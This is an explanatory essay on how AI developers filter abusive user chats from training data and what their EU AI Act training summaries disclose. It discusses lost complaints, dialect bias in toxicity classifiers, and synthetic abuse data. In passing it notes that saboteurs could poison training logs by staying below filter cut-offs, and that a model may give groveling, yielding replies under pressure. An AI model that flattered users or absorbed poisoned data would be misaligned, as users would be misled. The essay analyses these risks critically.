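The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained each model on, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Days later, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most of them a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness.

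The summaries confirm that the companies train on user chats, but say little about filtering. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has one sentence about removing illegal material, by means "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is slightly more specific, saying its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers, and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known illegal ones. SpacexAI also mentions keyword rules and classifiers, and describes its training data as "filtered for quality and safety" without explaining what that means.

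More detailed answers to this question would still leave out most hostile users, because the official form covers only illegal content and insulting a chatbot is usually legal.

Independent reviewers have found the same lack of detail elsewhere. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services mention automated filtering or detection in their terms, but none describes the methods. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI zero points for disclosure of how it uses data from its products in training and how it processes training data.

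In these documents, none of the five companies discloses

- whether it trains on chats that are abusive but break no rule,
- what share of chats it removes for abuse, or how often it removes harmless ones by mistake,
- whether it judges each message alone or also looks at the user's other messages,
- whether it counts ratings from abusive users.

Meta's research papers cover some of these questions for BlenderBot 3x and for later experiments, but not for the assistant people use now. The companies have one decent reason for keeping quiet, since a saboteur who knew the exact cut-off could stay just below it. That would justify withholding the cut-off but is a poor reason to withhold the share of chats removed.

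### Complaints lost with the insults

A filter that removes hostile messages also removes justified complaints, and one that removes every message from hostile users removes even more. Suppose 900 calm users each make one justified complaint and 100 angry users each make four. Removing everything the angry users sent would discard 400 of the 1,300 complaints, or 31%. The discarded complaints are probably the ones about the model's most persistent mistakes, since repeated mistakes make people angry.

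If a company discards every conversation in which a user lost their temper, it also affects which replies the model learns to avoid, because the replies that provoked the anger never get a bad score. The same thing happened with Composer's broken tool calls, which were discarded instead of being scored as failures.

A developer can waste less data by keeping the complaint and dropping the insult, as the judge in OpenClaw-RL is supposed to do, or by keeping the bad reply as an example of what to avoid, as Meta did for BlenderBot 3x. Both require checking that the complaint is true, which is much harder than detecting rudeness.

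### Dialects that look hostile to a classifier

Toxicity classifiers also flag harmless messages. They are known to produce more false alarms for African American English, and they can mistake friendly swearing for abuse. If the filter removes these messages, the model gets fewer examples of harmless conversation from people who talk this way.

Taking a user's other messages into account protects people whose other messages score well, but not people whose messages the classifier consistently misreads. In the example above, the friendly user's outburst was kept because their nine other messages scored well. If someone writes in a dialect the classifier misreads, all ten of their harmless messages might get an f of 0.4. Their average is then also 0.4, so every message scores 0.4 whatever the value of α, and a cut-off of 0.5 removes all ten. The method relies on the classifier's mistakes being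 scattered among users, but mistakes about a dialect fall on the same people every time.

SafetyMix couldn't have revealed this problem, because the researchers assigned messages to users at random from a common pool. When all the users were honest, filtering raised the error rate by at most two points. To detect it, a developer would have to measure false alarms separately for each dialect, preferably with labels from people who speak that dialect.

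### A model that has never seen an insult

If a company removes all hostility from its logs, the model can't learn from them how to respond to hostility. This may not matter much for a model that already responds well. But in Cheruvu and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-2-Chat, training on considerate replies to toxic messages worked far better than filtering out the toxic replies.

Companies can train a model to handle abuse using artificial conversations instead of real ones. Anthropic used artificial conversations to teach Claude not to give in under pressure, and OpenAI lists safety as one purpose of the training data it generates with its own models. The company chooses both the insult and the reply, and a saboteur can't plant anything in them. But artificial examples may be too tidy. Real users mix abuse with correct complaints, pasted text and half-finished requests, and a model trained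 only on plain insults might not recognize the request in such a message.

A filter that checks only users' messages could delete an insult but keep the model's groveling reply, which is probably riskier than keeping both. The filter should either remove both or keep the insult as context and replace the reply with a better one.
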